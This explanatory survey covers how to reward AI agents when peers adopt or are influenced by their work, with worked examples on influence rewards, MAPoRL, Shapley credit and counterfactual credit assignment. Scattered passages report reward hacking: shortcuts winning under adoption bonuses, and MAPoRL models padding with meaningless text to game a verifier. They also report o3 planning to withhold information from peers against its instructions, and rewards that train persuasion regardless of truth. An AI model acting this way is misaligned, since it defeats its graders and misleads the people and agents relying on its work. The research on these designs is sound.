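# Rewarding AI agents when other agents adopt their contributions

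## What does it mean to reward an agent when others adopt its work?

An AI agent is a program that acts to complete a task. Most agents today are language models with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and many of them work alongside other agents. One agent might write code that another calls, propose an answer that others accept, or publish a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions or code that other agents can reuse. With an adoption-contingent reward, the agent that offers the work (the contributor) is rewarded only if other agents (the adopters) use or accept it, or in proportion to how much they do.

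A reward is a number that an agent receives, through training or a payment scheme, and is pushed to increase. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A payment scheme does not change the parameters. For example, a marketplace might add credits to the agent's account, or the instructions might mention a bonus, and this works only as far as the model acts on that information. A result from one kind of reward may not hold for the other.

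In both cases the number stands in for something the designer wants but finds hard to measure. An agent that finds a flaw in the grading can get a high number without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An adoption count is vulnerable to this because the graders are other agents, which may check the work badly or be earning a bonus of their own.

### Five things a reward can depend on

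The simplest reward depends only on how well an agent does its own tasks. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents under this rule. An agent could copy the skill file a peer was using, but the peer earned no reward for being copied.

A group-contingent reward, or team reward, depends on how the whole group performs. It gives every member a stake in the others' success, but it also rewards free-riders, which benefit from others' work while contributing little. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the rewards used for teams of language models into eight families, including individual rewards, team rewards and weighted mixtures. None of the eight is defined by adoption by peers.

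An influence reward gives an agent credit for changing what another agent does. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known version for small game-playing agents. Each agent's reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c measures how far its action shifted the other agents' choices, and α and β are weights. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that c does not take into account whether the shift helped anyone. Jaques and colleagues found more cooperation in their two games but warned that an agent might also influence others in a non-cooperative way.

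Adoption is narrower than influence because it requires a peer to take up the contribution itself, for example by copying a method, accepting an answer or running code. An agent that talks a peer out of a good plan has influenced the peer, but the peer has not adopted anything. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) defines a similar reward for agents that are not language models. An agent earns it by producing a pattern of actions and then observing the same pattern from its partner. The reward counts only patterns that the agent actively produced, because a plain measure of imitation would also reward two idle agents for matching each other. It still detects only a match, not whether one agent copied the other. *EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace for language-model agents that pays the creator of a skill for each validated reuse.

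The fifth possibility is to reward an agent for the benefit the adopter gets. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to answer a question, read each other's answers and revise over several turns. A separate verifier model scored each answer by its estimated probability of being correct. The reward for an answer combined its own score with the average score of all the agents in later turns. With three turns and no discount for delay, a third of the reward for a first answer came from its own score and two thirds from the group's later scores, so a wrong answer that persuaded others lowered its author's reward. The later scores also include answers that peers would have got right anyway. Excluding their effect requires estimating the contribution's marginal effect, which is the group's result with the contribution minus the result without it.

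One formula covers most of these designs:

reward to A = r + a × N + b × G

Here r is A's own result, accounting for the resources A used in the work. N is the number of adoptions, and G is the work's gain or loss to the rest of the group. The weights a and b set how much N and G count. If both are zero, A earns only its own result. An influence reward replaces N with a measure of changed behaviour. In training, G is usually the whole group's score, because one agent's contribution is hard to isolate. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) uses a formula of this kind without the adoption term. Each agent gets its local reward plus a share of the global reward, and the share depends on how closely the agent's local rewards have moved with the global one.

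Theory offers little help in choosing the weights. Zhang found that designers had set them by hand in every mixed reward in the survey. The weights can also change during training. The company Moonshot gave the agent that coordinates its Kimi K2.5 swarm extra reward for running work in parallel and for getting helper agents to finish, then reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on. If the bonuses had stayed, the coordinator would have had a reason to start helpers it did not need.

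### A helper and a shortcut

A small example shows the effect of choosing different weights. Agent A works with three other agents and can write a helper, write a shortcut, or write nothing and earn zero. The helper is a useful piece of code that takes A 2 points of effort and gains each adopter 1 point. The shortcut passes the visible check and takes A only 0.5 points of effort, but each adopter later loses 1 point because of it. All three other agents adopt whichever one A offers.

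| What A's reward depends on | a | b | A's net pay for the helper | A's net pay for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Own result plus an equal quarter of the group's gain | 0 | ¼ | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Own result plus the group's whole gain | 0 | 1 | +1 | −3.5 |
| Own result plus 1 point per adoption | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2.5 |

If A is rewarded only for its own result, it loses points by writing either the helper or the shortcut, so it writes nothing, even though the helper would leave the four agents 1 point better off in total. If the gain is split four ways, A receives 0.75 of the helper's 3 points but spends 2 points writing it, a loss of 1.25. A would lose the same amount with the shortcut, which takes few points to write but leaves A with a quarter of the damage. If A is instead credited with the whole effect on the group, its reward equals the group's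 net result, which is a gain of 1 point for the helper and a large loss for the shortcut.

The adoption bonus also gives A the same net reward of +1 for the helper, but it gives A more for the shortcut. Raising a cannot change this order, because three peers adopt in either case and the increase adds the same amount to both rewards. The shortcut stays 1.5 points ahead because the deduction for writing it is that much smaller. The helper overtakes the shortcut only when b exceeds a quarter. A reward that combines a and b can therefore work. With both at one half, A earns +1 for the helper and −0.5 for the shortcut.

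Better checking by the adopters would also help, but at least two of the three peers must reject the shortcut before honest work earns A more. If two still take it, A earns 1.5 from the shortcut under the pure adoption bonus, which is more than it earns from the helper.

Giving A one point for every point its adopters gain would produce the same figures as rewarding it for the group's whole gain, since nobody else is affected here. In a real team the two figures differ because the group's result also depends on everything else its members do. Zhang argues that under a shared reward, the effect of any single decision becomes harder to pick out as the record of the work grows longer. Measuring each adopter's benefit avoids some of that noise, but somebody has to wait for the later loss to appear and then trace it back to the shortcut. Counting adoptions is much easier, which is a large part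 of its appeal.

### Why designers want such rewards

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) observes that almost all agent memory belongs to a single agent or organisation, even when it concerns tools and code that many others use, so every agent has to relearn the same things.

The helper's problem is that some useful work never gets done because it uses the contributor's resources and benefits someone else. Jha and colleagues connect it to older research in economics and animal behaviour: learning from others is valuable only if someone searches independently, but each individual does better when someone else does the searching. In their experiments with skill files, groups whose members could copy one another built on fewer independent discoveries than groups whose members could not. Wang and colleagues argue for paying creators when their work is reused because agents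 spend computing power and tokens to produce it. Continuing income from a skill is meant to make a reusable tool worth more to its author than a one-off solution.

Some models withhold work that already exists, even when they would lose nothing by sharing it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model play a 20-round game in which each task needed pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what perfect play would achieve, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

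To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private notes included plans to withhold information as a bargaining chip, even though it had nothing to gain by bargaining in this game.

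They then offered $1,000 for each piece an agent truthfully sent, a tenth of the value of a task. Output nearly tripled for o3 and rose by 75% for GPT-5-mini. It hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, and fell by about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Spelling out the best procedure (request what is missing, send when asked, submit at once) raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99%, more than the bonus did, but the bonus worked much better for o3. All eight models in the study date from 2025, so the study supports using a small incentive more strongly than it predicts which current models would need one.

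### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to vary only an adoption bonus among language-model agents. The bonus that Yadav and colleagues tested comes close in that it isolates a payment for sharing, but it rewarded sending a piece whether or not the recipient used it. The game also cancelled duplicate transfers, so an agent could not collect twice for sending the same piece, and the bonus applied only to true values. An agent paid per adoption in an open setting would face neither restriction unless the designer added it.

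An experiment in *MAPoRL* comes closest to directly testing rewards for an agent's effect on its peers. It gave an agent a bonus when the majority of the other agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and a matching penalty when they moved the other way. One setting applied this to agents whose own answer had been right, and another to agents whose answer had been wrong but might still have contained something useful. Park and colleagues report that the first setting worsened the outcome it targeted by 1.3%, while the second improved its targeted outcome by 17%.

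The two columns of percentages appear to have their labels swapped. Calculated from the stated definitions, both bonuses helped slightly, and under either labeling the changes amount to less than a third of a percentage point of all cases. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The bonus also depended on peers becoming right, so the experiment tested rewarding benefit. It did not test rewarding adoption alone, the case in which the shortcut is the winning strategy.

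Marketplaces reward agents when others adopt their work, but they have not yet provided a clean comparison. The evidence for EpochX consists of individual cases. *Behind EvoMap* (2026) reports that EvoMap, another network of agents, mixes credits for adoption with credits for publishing and completing tasks. Jha and colleagues study the opposite condition, in which an agent receives no reward when others copy it, and they name incentives as a subject for future research.

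The evidence on honesty is partly by analogy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces reward hacking to a reward for changing beliefs that does not specify how they should be changed. A reward based on adoption counts likewise does not specify how an agent should get its work adopted. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a closer case, in which agents' reported confidence affects which of them a system selects, and designs payments that remove the direct gain from being chosen.

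The missing experiment looks feasible. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes a shared repository where some agents store their work and others retrieve it, with a record of each item's source. A researcher could count adoptions there, reward them in some groups but not others, and track what the adopters gained or lost.

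## How can influence on other agents be made part of a training reward?

To reward one agent for influencing another, the training software must measure how much the first agent changed the second's behaviour. Observing their actions is not enough, because if agent K walks towards an apple and agent J follows, J may have been heading there already. Jaques and colleagues, who introduced the social influence reward in 2018, compared J's likely behaviour after K's actual move with J's likely behaviour if K had done something else. Later designs for language models make similar comparisons, and several also check whether the change helped the peer.

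### The counterfactual calculation

At each step of the game K earns αe + βc, where e is its own score and c is its influence. The training software calculates c in four steps:

1. It looks up how likely J is to take each possible action, given what K has just done.
2. It swaps K's action for each alternative and looks up J's probabilities again.
3. It averages all these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions K was more likely to take. The average describes how J would behave if it took no account of K.
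4. It measures the gap between J's actual probabilities and that average, then adds up the gaps for all of K's peers.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each of J's possible actions, the software divides the actual probability by the average one, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by the actual probability. It then adds the results to get the divergence.

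Suppose K either walks or waits, each half of the time. If K walks, J sets off with a probability of 90%. If K waits, J sets off with a probability of 30%. J's average is therefore 60%. When K walks, its influence is

c = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

When K waits, J becomes less likely to move than usual, and the same formula gives 0.184. K earns a reward in both cases because J responds to both actions. If J ignored K, both rewards would be zero.

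The average of the two numbers, 0.205, is the mutual information between the agents' actions, or how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. Jaques and colleagues proved that the average influence reward always equals this mutual information. K therefore earns nothing by walking every time, since J's average behaviour would then be the same as its behaviour after a walk. If K walks only a fifth of the time, each walk earns 0.510, but each wait earns only 0.031 and the average drops to 0.127. K does best when it varies its actions and J can learn something from each of them.

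The method also works with measures other than KL divergence. The best runs of the basic version used two related measures, and Jaques and colleagues found that the choice made little difference.

### Results in two apple games

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five small neural networks on two games in which each apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so overpicking depletes the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others clean or hold back from picking, but the group does better when everyone cooperates.

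The main baseline used the same learning algorithm with no influence reward. Another baseline let agents see their peers' actions without rewarding influence, which helped somewhat, but less than the influence reward. The table gives the group's final score for the main baseline, an earlier method that penalised agents for unequal scores, and three versions of the influence reward.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
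|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal scores (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence that each agent estimates for itself | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the baseline in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. Unlike the influence reward, that method needed access to every agent's score.

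In one Cleanup run, only one agent had the influence reward. It walked only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about. A peer that could not see the apples could therefore tell from the agent's movements whether any had grown. This signal emerged without being programmed, because an agent gains influence when its peers can learn something from what it does.

Jaques and colleagues also built a simple game in which one agent could either free another from a box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents trained on their own score never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box both changed the other agent's behaviour and helped it, and the game offered no equally influential way to do harm, so the result does not separate influence from help.

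The scores in the table come from the best settings for each method, with five runs per setting. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer picker makes the group's score misleadingly high. The influence versions still scored higher when the researchers adjusted the scores for equality. In Cleanup, the best setting for influence through actions also rewarded the responding agent, so the score of 190 does not isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer.

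### Two assumptions and a safeguard

The basic version relies on centralised training, in which the software can read J's probabilities from J's network. A contributor to an open marketplace cannot read its adopters' probabilities in this way. The basic version also allows influence in only one direction. Agents with the influence reward act first, and the agents they influence do not count as influencers.

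Jaques and colleagues later dropped both assumptions. Each agent learned to predict its peers' next actions and used the predictions to calculate its own influence reward. It earned the reward only for influencing peers it could see, because it could predict their actions more accurately. The reward measured an agent's effect on a peer's next action rather than its action in the same step, so every agent could influence every other.

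In the message version, agents sent each other simple symbols. The influence reward trained the part of the network that chose the symbols, while the game score alone trained the part that chose actions. A listener therefore had no reason to act on a message unless doing so helped it collect apples. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with α set to zero.

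Jaques and colleagues expected influential messages to be useful under this arrangement, and found some support for this. Across 100 combinations of settings and runs, agents that responded more to messages also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Useful messages could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if well-trained agents both listen more and play better. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender of unreliable messages would lose its influence over time. This would not happen if agents met only once.

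The safeguard depends on how the listener learns. If the listener never finds out about bad results, or is rewarded for agreeing, the sender has much less reason to be useful.

### From changing a peer to helping it

The influence reward does not depend on where J ends up. For example, K's influence is 0.226 whether J gains a point by following K to an apple or loses a point by following K into a trap.

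*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) puts three possible rewards into a single formula. The first is influence alone, as in the work of Jaques and colleagues. The second is influence multiplied by the reward the peer receives. The third is how much the contributor's message or action raises the peer's expected future reward. The table applies all three to the example, assuming that J sets off after K walks.

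| What K earns for walking | J finds an apple | J walks into a trap | J gains a point whatever it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Influence × J's reward | +0.226 | −0.226 | +0.226 |
| Rise in J's expected reward | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The 0.3 is the increase in J's chance of setting off, from 60% to 90%, when K walks. Multiplying influence by J's reward stops K from earning a reward when it leads J into a trap. But it still gives K credit for influencing a peer that would have done well anyway, as the last column shows. The rise in expected reward avoids that problem, but in practice it depends on a learned prediction of how well J will do, which may be wrong.

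Kölle and colleagues trained four small agents with each reward separately. An agent could consume items from its own production line, or it could explore, which brought no immediate reward but could raise production for everyone. All three rewards led to higher group scores than curiosity alone. Influence multiplied by the peer's reward gave the highest and steadiest scores, while influence alone led to the most exploration. The peer's reward here included a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The results come from one simple task with three runs per setting. Exploring also benefited the whole group, so an agent that influenced its peers to explore was usually helping them, whichever reward it was trained with.

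A language model can help a peer by moving it towards a known right answer. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of Among Us, a game in which most players are crewmates who try to work out through discussion which player is the hidden imposter. The software recorded whom each crewmate would vote for before the discussion and after each message. The reward for a message depended on how much it raised the other crewmates' belief that the true imposter was guilty, so a convincing accusation against an innocent player would lower its sender's reward.

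The crewmates also practised listening by predicting who the imposter was after each message. With both kinds of training, they won about twice as often as crewmates trained by standard reinforcement learning.

This reward works because the software has a record of who the imposter is. If the same before-and-after comparison uses the speaker's preferred outcome instead of the true answer, it trains agents to persuade others whether or not they are right. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) did this by rewarding messages that moved peers' votes in a target direction. When nobody knows the right answer, a designer might reward an agent for increasing another agent's control over its own future, whatever that other agent's task may be. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* defines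 an altruistic agent as one that acts this way.

### How MAPoRL trains a discussion

MAPoRL, which trains language models that discuss a problem, rewards each answer for its own verifier score and for the group's later scores, so the rewards depend heavily on the verifier's accuracy. Park and colleagues trained the verifier on examples of right and wrong solutions. It correctly judged about 91% of solutions to a set of school mathematics problems and 92% on a set of puzzles about whether one statement follows from another.

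From the second turn onwards, each agent's instructions include its own earlier answer, its peers' answers and the verifier's score for each. An agent therefore has a fairly reliable guide to the quality of a peer's answer when deciding whether to adopt it, which adopters in other settings may lack.

Park and colleagues trained all the agents together, and they used a simplified two-turn game to explain why. Each of two agents can contribute to a joint attempt or work alone. Working alone earns R_ind immediately, which is more than the R_col for contributing. If both contribute in the first turn, however, each earns a larger reward, R_syn, in the second. When the partner contributes with probability π, an agent does better by contributing if

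π × (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col.

With rewards of 1 for joint success, 0.6 for working alone and 0.4 for contributing, the partner has to contribute at least half the time for contributing to be worthwhile. An agent trained with a fixed, unhelpful partner will therefore learn to work alone. If the partner is also learning, both agents can come to expect cooperation.

Training made the models better at using a discussion. Models trained on the logic puzzles answered 67.7% of the mathematics problems correctly in the first turn and 72.0% in the third. Untrained models started at the same level but fell to 64.0%. When Park and colleagues gave the models only the question, without the discussion, models trained on a task did about as well on it as untrained ones. The improvement therefore seems to come from how the agents used each other's answers.

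### Bonuses for changing one's own answer or other agents' answers

MAPoRL can add two kinds of bonus to the verifier's score. One kind, the α incentives, gives an agent a bonus for revising its own answer from wrong to right and subtracts the same amount for revising it from right to wrong. The amount is α1 if most of the other agents were right before the revision and α0 if most were wrong. Raising α1 encourages an agent to accept good advice, and raising α0 encourages it to improve on a mistaken majority.

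The β incentives reward or penalise an agent in the same way when the majority of the other agents changes its answer. The amount is β1 if the agent's own earlier answer was right and β0 if it was wrong.

Unlike the reward of Jaques and colleagues, these bonuses are computed without estimating what the peers would have done otherwise. An agent with the right answer earns β1 whenever the majority switches to that answer, even if the others were following the verifier's scores. Identifying whose message caused the change is a separate credit assignment problem.

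Park and colleagues tested the bonuses in two-turn discussions, raising one of them to 2 and comparing the result with a run without bonuses. They report changes of −1.32% for β1 and +17.2% for β0. These are relative changes in a small difference, not changes in accuracy. The difference is how often the majority moved from wrong to right minus how often it moved from right to wrong. The table gives the underlying figures as percentages of all cases.

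| Bonus | Agent was right: majority got worse | Agent was right: majority got better | Net | Agent was wrong: majority got worse | Agent was wrong: majority got better | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 2.21 | +1.51 | 4.53 | 2.26 | −2.27 |
| β1 = 2 | 0.69 | 2.30 | +1.61 | 4.61 | 2.31 | −2.30 |
| β0 = 2 | 0.11 | 1.88 | +1.77 | 3.60 | 1.61 | −1.99 |

The paper prints 6.86 in place of 0.69, but only 0.69 fits the net figure it gives for that row.

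The −1.32% reported for β1 is the change from −2.27 to −2.30 in cases where the agent was wrong, but β1 applies only when the agent was right. The +17.2% reported for β0 is the change from 1.51 to 1.77 in cases where the agent was right, but β0 applies only when the agent was wrong. The swapped column labels explain both mismatches. If each bonus is matched with the cases it applies to, β1 improved the net figure by 6.6% and β0 improved it by 12.3%.

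The α results have a smaller problem. Park and colleagues report gains of 9.5% from α1 and 2.57% from α0. The α1 gain follows from the underlying numbers, but the α0 gain depends on a baseline of 6.61 percentage points. The paper's own figures give a baseline of 6.81, which turns the gain into a very slight loss.

Park and colleagues conclude from the β0 result that rewarding useful wrong answers greatly improved collaboration, but the table gives little support for this. With the β0 bonus, a wrong answer came before an improvement in the majority in 1.61% of cases, down from 2.26% without it. The net figure rose only because the majority also got worse less often. All four kinds of change became rarer, which looks more like agents keeping their answers than wrong answers becoming more helpful.

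The net effects are also very small, at most 0.28 percentage points in the cases a β bonus applied to. The paper does not name the dataset used for this comparison, but if it was one of the two test sets, which contained 1,319 and 1,200 questions, the largest change amounts to three or four questions per agent. The paper also gives no margins of error. In longer discussions with all four bonuses switched on, Park and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as relatively modest. The experiment is weak evidence that such bonuses help a little when small models have access to a good verifier's scores. It does not show whether rewarding influence works better when the contributor is right or when it is wrong.

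Rewarding improvement also encourages agents to exploit whatever measures it. During MAPoRL's development, models raised their verifier scores with answers that contained hardly any reasoning, and on the logic puzzles some produced meaningless text to reach the minimum length. Others repeated words or put stray symbols after the final answer. Park and colleagues added penalties and an extra check on the reasoning, which greatly reduced the problem.

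### From benefit to adoption

A reward can include a peer's progress without measuring influence. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training in which every agent earns as much for its teammates' progress as for its own. As training went on, the agents more often planned to help, offered help and credited teammates with work. In an American football betting task, one agent found that the model it was expecting was missing from the shared workspace. It asked the teammate building the model how the work was going and offered to help. These measures count plans and offers, so they do not show how useful the help was, and the paper does not present the results as a general pattern.

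None of these rewards depends on adoption itself, and there still appears to be no study that varies only a reward for adoption by peers. The closest design rewards a model for reusing its own work. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, had a model attempt two similar tasks in a row. During the first task, the model could write skills as short programs, which it could then use in the second. Their method, SAGE, adds one point to the first attempt's reward if both attempts succeed and the second uses a skill from the first. The second attempt also earns an extra point if it succeeds using such a skill.

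Under this rule, reuse earns a bonus only if the later task succeeds, so the shortcut from the earlier example would earn its author no bonus if it made the next task fail. But SAGE does not check whether the skill was needed, so a harmless but useless skill earns the full bonus if the second attempt calls it and succeeds.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating everyday apps through code. The tasks come in groups of three, and the model completed every task in 60.7% of the groups, compared with 51.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning without a skill library. It also generated less than half as much text. The gain cannot all be attributed to the bonus, because the method also added the library itself and training on pairs of tasks, among other differences. Because the same model writes and reuses the skills, and its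 reward covers both tasks, it has much less to gain from a bad skill than a contributor whose adopters bear the losses.

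## Who deserves the credit when several agents' work is combined?

An adoption count records that one agent used another's work, but not how much the work helped or who did the hard part. Suppose agent A writes a useful function and agent B publishes a wrapper, which just calls A's function under a more convenient name. If three other agents call the wrapper, B gets three adoptions and A gets one, from B, even though nearly all the benefit comes from A's function.

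When agents publish near-duplicates, the adoptions are split among them. If four agents publish almost the same function and twelve peers each choose one at random, each of the four agents gets about three adoptions. A less useful function with no near-duplicates could easily get more. An adoption also counts in full even if the peer would have completed its task just as well without the function.

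To correct these errors, a designer has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues applies this comparison to a peer's behaviour, while credit assignment applies it to the group's result.

### Marginal contributions and Shapley values

A difference reward equals an agent's marginal contribution, which is the group's result with the agent's work minus the result without it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a version that replaces the agent's action with a default one instead of deleting it. In either version, the agent's choices do not affect the subtracted result, so any action that raises the agent's reward by one point also raises the group's result by one point.

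Shapley values divide credit for the whole result among the contributors. A contribution's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result when contributions are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose an encoder and a decoder are worth 6 points together and nothing alone. Removing either one loses all 6 points, so each has a marginal contribution of 6. Under the Shapley method, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each averages 3 across the two possible orders.

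Now suppose there are two sorting functions, and the group gets 6 points whether it has one or both. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so each has a marginal contribution of 0, although the group would lose 6 points without both. Under the Shapley method, the first function added contributes 6 points and the second contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each again averages 3.

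| Two contributions | Value of each alone | Value together | Marginal contributions | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Two equivalent sorting functions | 6 and 6 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| A's function and B's wrapper | 6 and 0 | 7 | 7 and 1 | 6.5 and 0.5 |

Both methods handle the wrapper well. In the last row, the wrapper adds one point of convenience and A's function provides the rest of the value, so A gets most of the credit.

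The marginal contributions of the encoder and decoder add up to 12, twice what the group gained. This does no harm in training, where rewards do not come out of a budget, but a marketplace with 6 points to distribute would run short. For the two sorting functions, difference rewards give neither author anything, even though the group needs one of the functions.

Shapley values always add up to the group's result. According to Zhang, they also give equal contributors equal credit and give none to a contributor that adds nothing. An equal split among everyone who added something would also meet these three conditions. The Shapley value is the only method that also meets a fourth, that credits for separate tasks can be added together.

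Shapley values can also reward copying. If A has already published a sorting function and B publishes a copy of it, A's share falls from 6 to 3 and B earns 3, although the group has gained nothing. If B publishes two copies under different names, B earns 4 and A earns 2. Paying each author only for the value their work added when it was published would give the copies nothing, but it would also give the encoder's author nothing if the decoder came second. The table's values are the same whether B copied the function or invented it independently, so a designer also needs a record of who wrote what, and when.

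### Replacing one message and running the rest again

Both methods need the results of runs that never took place. When agents communicate only in text, software can often carry out those runs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Trace Is the State* to assign credit to single messages. Their method, C3, replaces one message, lets the team finish the task and compares the rewards.

Their main example is a team of two. A Reasoner writes a plan for solving a mathematics problem, and an Actor reads the plan and writes the solution. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C3 values a plan in four steps:

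1. It restores the record of the run to the point just before the Reasoner wrote the plan.
2. It has the Reasoner write several alternative plans from the same starting point.
3. It gives each plan to the Actor, lets the team finish several times and averages the rewards.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the other plans.

Suppose there are four plans and the Actor tries each one four times, getting three, two, one and no right answers. The best plan has an average reward of 0.75 and the other three average 0.25, so its credit is +0.5. The worst plan's credit is −0.5.

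This method compares a plan with others that the same model might have written, not with having no plan. If all the Reasoner's plans were equally excellent, each would earn zero credit. That suits training, which aims to make a model's better messages more likely, but it would be a poor way to divide a payment between the Reasoner and the Actor.

Chen and colleagues compared C3's rankings of four alternative plans with reference rankings based on 16 new runs per plan. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. C3 used only four runs per plan and scored 0.69, close to the 0.73 scored by a second set of 16 runs. In practice 0.73 is about the highest score to expect, but a method could exceed it because the second set of runs was itself noisy.

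They also trained a critic, a model that predicts the reward from the text without running anything. It scored 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. The comparison used 79 of 100 test cases, excluding those in which the reference or either method gave all four plans the same rating.

### What better credit did for training

Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train the two-agent team and compared it with two existing methods. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit, based on the final result. MAPPO uses a learned critic. All three methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and learned from eight finished solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, at two different limits on message length.

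| Training method | Accuracy, 512-token limit | Accuracy, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 88.5% | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120 million |

The MAGRPO figure for the longer limit comes from before its training broke down. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 1.9%.

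With the short limit of 512 tokens, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 percentage points over five training runs per method. With the longer limit, it led by about half a point, based on one training run per method. The untrained model did better with the longer limit than any trained model with the short one. Much of the 8.3-point gain may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into 512 tokens, although the two tests also differed in how the models generated their answers.

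The saving in computation is clearer. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reused each plan. For every problem, it generated two plans and four solutions from each plan, which took 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs.

### Small effects are hard to measure

C3 becomes less reliable when a message has little effect on the result. Chen and colleagues split each message's runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain, and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain.

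The number of agents does not directly cause the drop. Chen and colleagues showed that the random error in a message's credit has a variance of

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

where n is the number of alternatives, B is the total number of runs used to compare them, and σ² is how much the reward varies after the same message. The formula does not include the number of agents, and it closely matched the error they observed in teams with 2 to 10 steps.

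The variance of the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain, while the noise roughly doubled. The alternatives differed so little because the first agent in the longer chain only restated the problem, and one restatement was about as good as another. On these figures, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take more than 100 runs per alternative in each half, instead of two.

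Near-zero credit is fair for a message that hardly matters, but it can be too low for a contribution that many agents adopt. A helper that makes each task slightly more likely to succeed could be very valuable across thousands of tasks, even though a few reruns of one task would not reveal the improvement.

Another of their tests shows that an agent's use of a message can be a poor measure of the message's value. They deleted the first agent's plan from 150 runs of a three-agent team. In the 52 cases where the choice of plan seemed to matter most, success fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. Success rates in individual cases rose or fell much more, partly by chance. The next agent had originally received a plan in every run, so counting the plans passed on would have given every plan the same credit.

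### Removing an agent's contribution

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by removing an agent's contribution instead of replacing it. Its method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which uses that reasoning to answer a question. The Solver also answers without seeing the reasoning, and the Thinker's marginal contribution is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets on its own.

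Some Solvers were more accurate alone than with a Thinker. If both agents receive the team's reward, a Thinker that lowers its Solver's accuracy still earns credit whenever the pair gets the answer right. Suppose a Solver is right 80% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the Thinker. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, both agents receive an average reward of 0.7, but the Thinker's marginal contribution is −0.1.

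CCPO bases the Solver's reward on a blend of its joint and solo scores. The joint score counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past. This gives the Solver less reason to rely on a Thinker that tends to mislead it.

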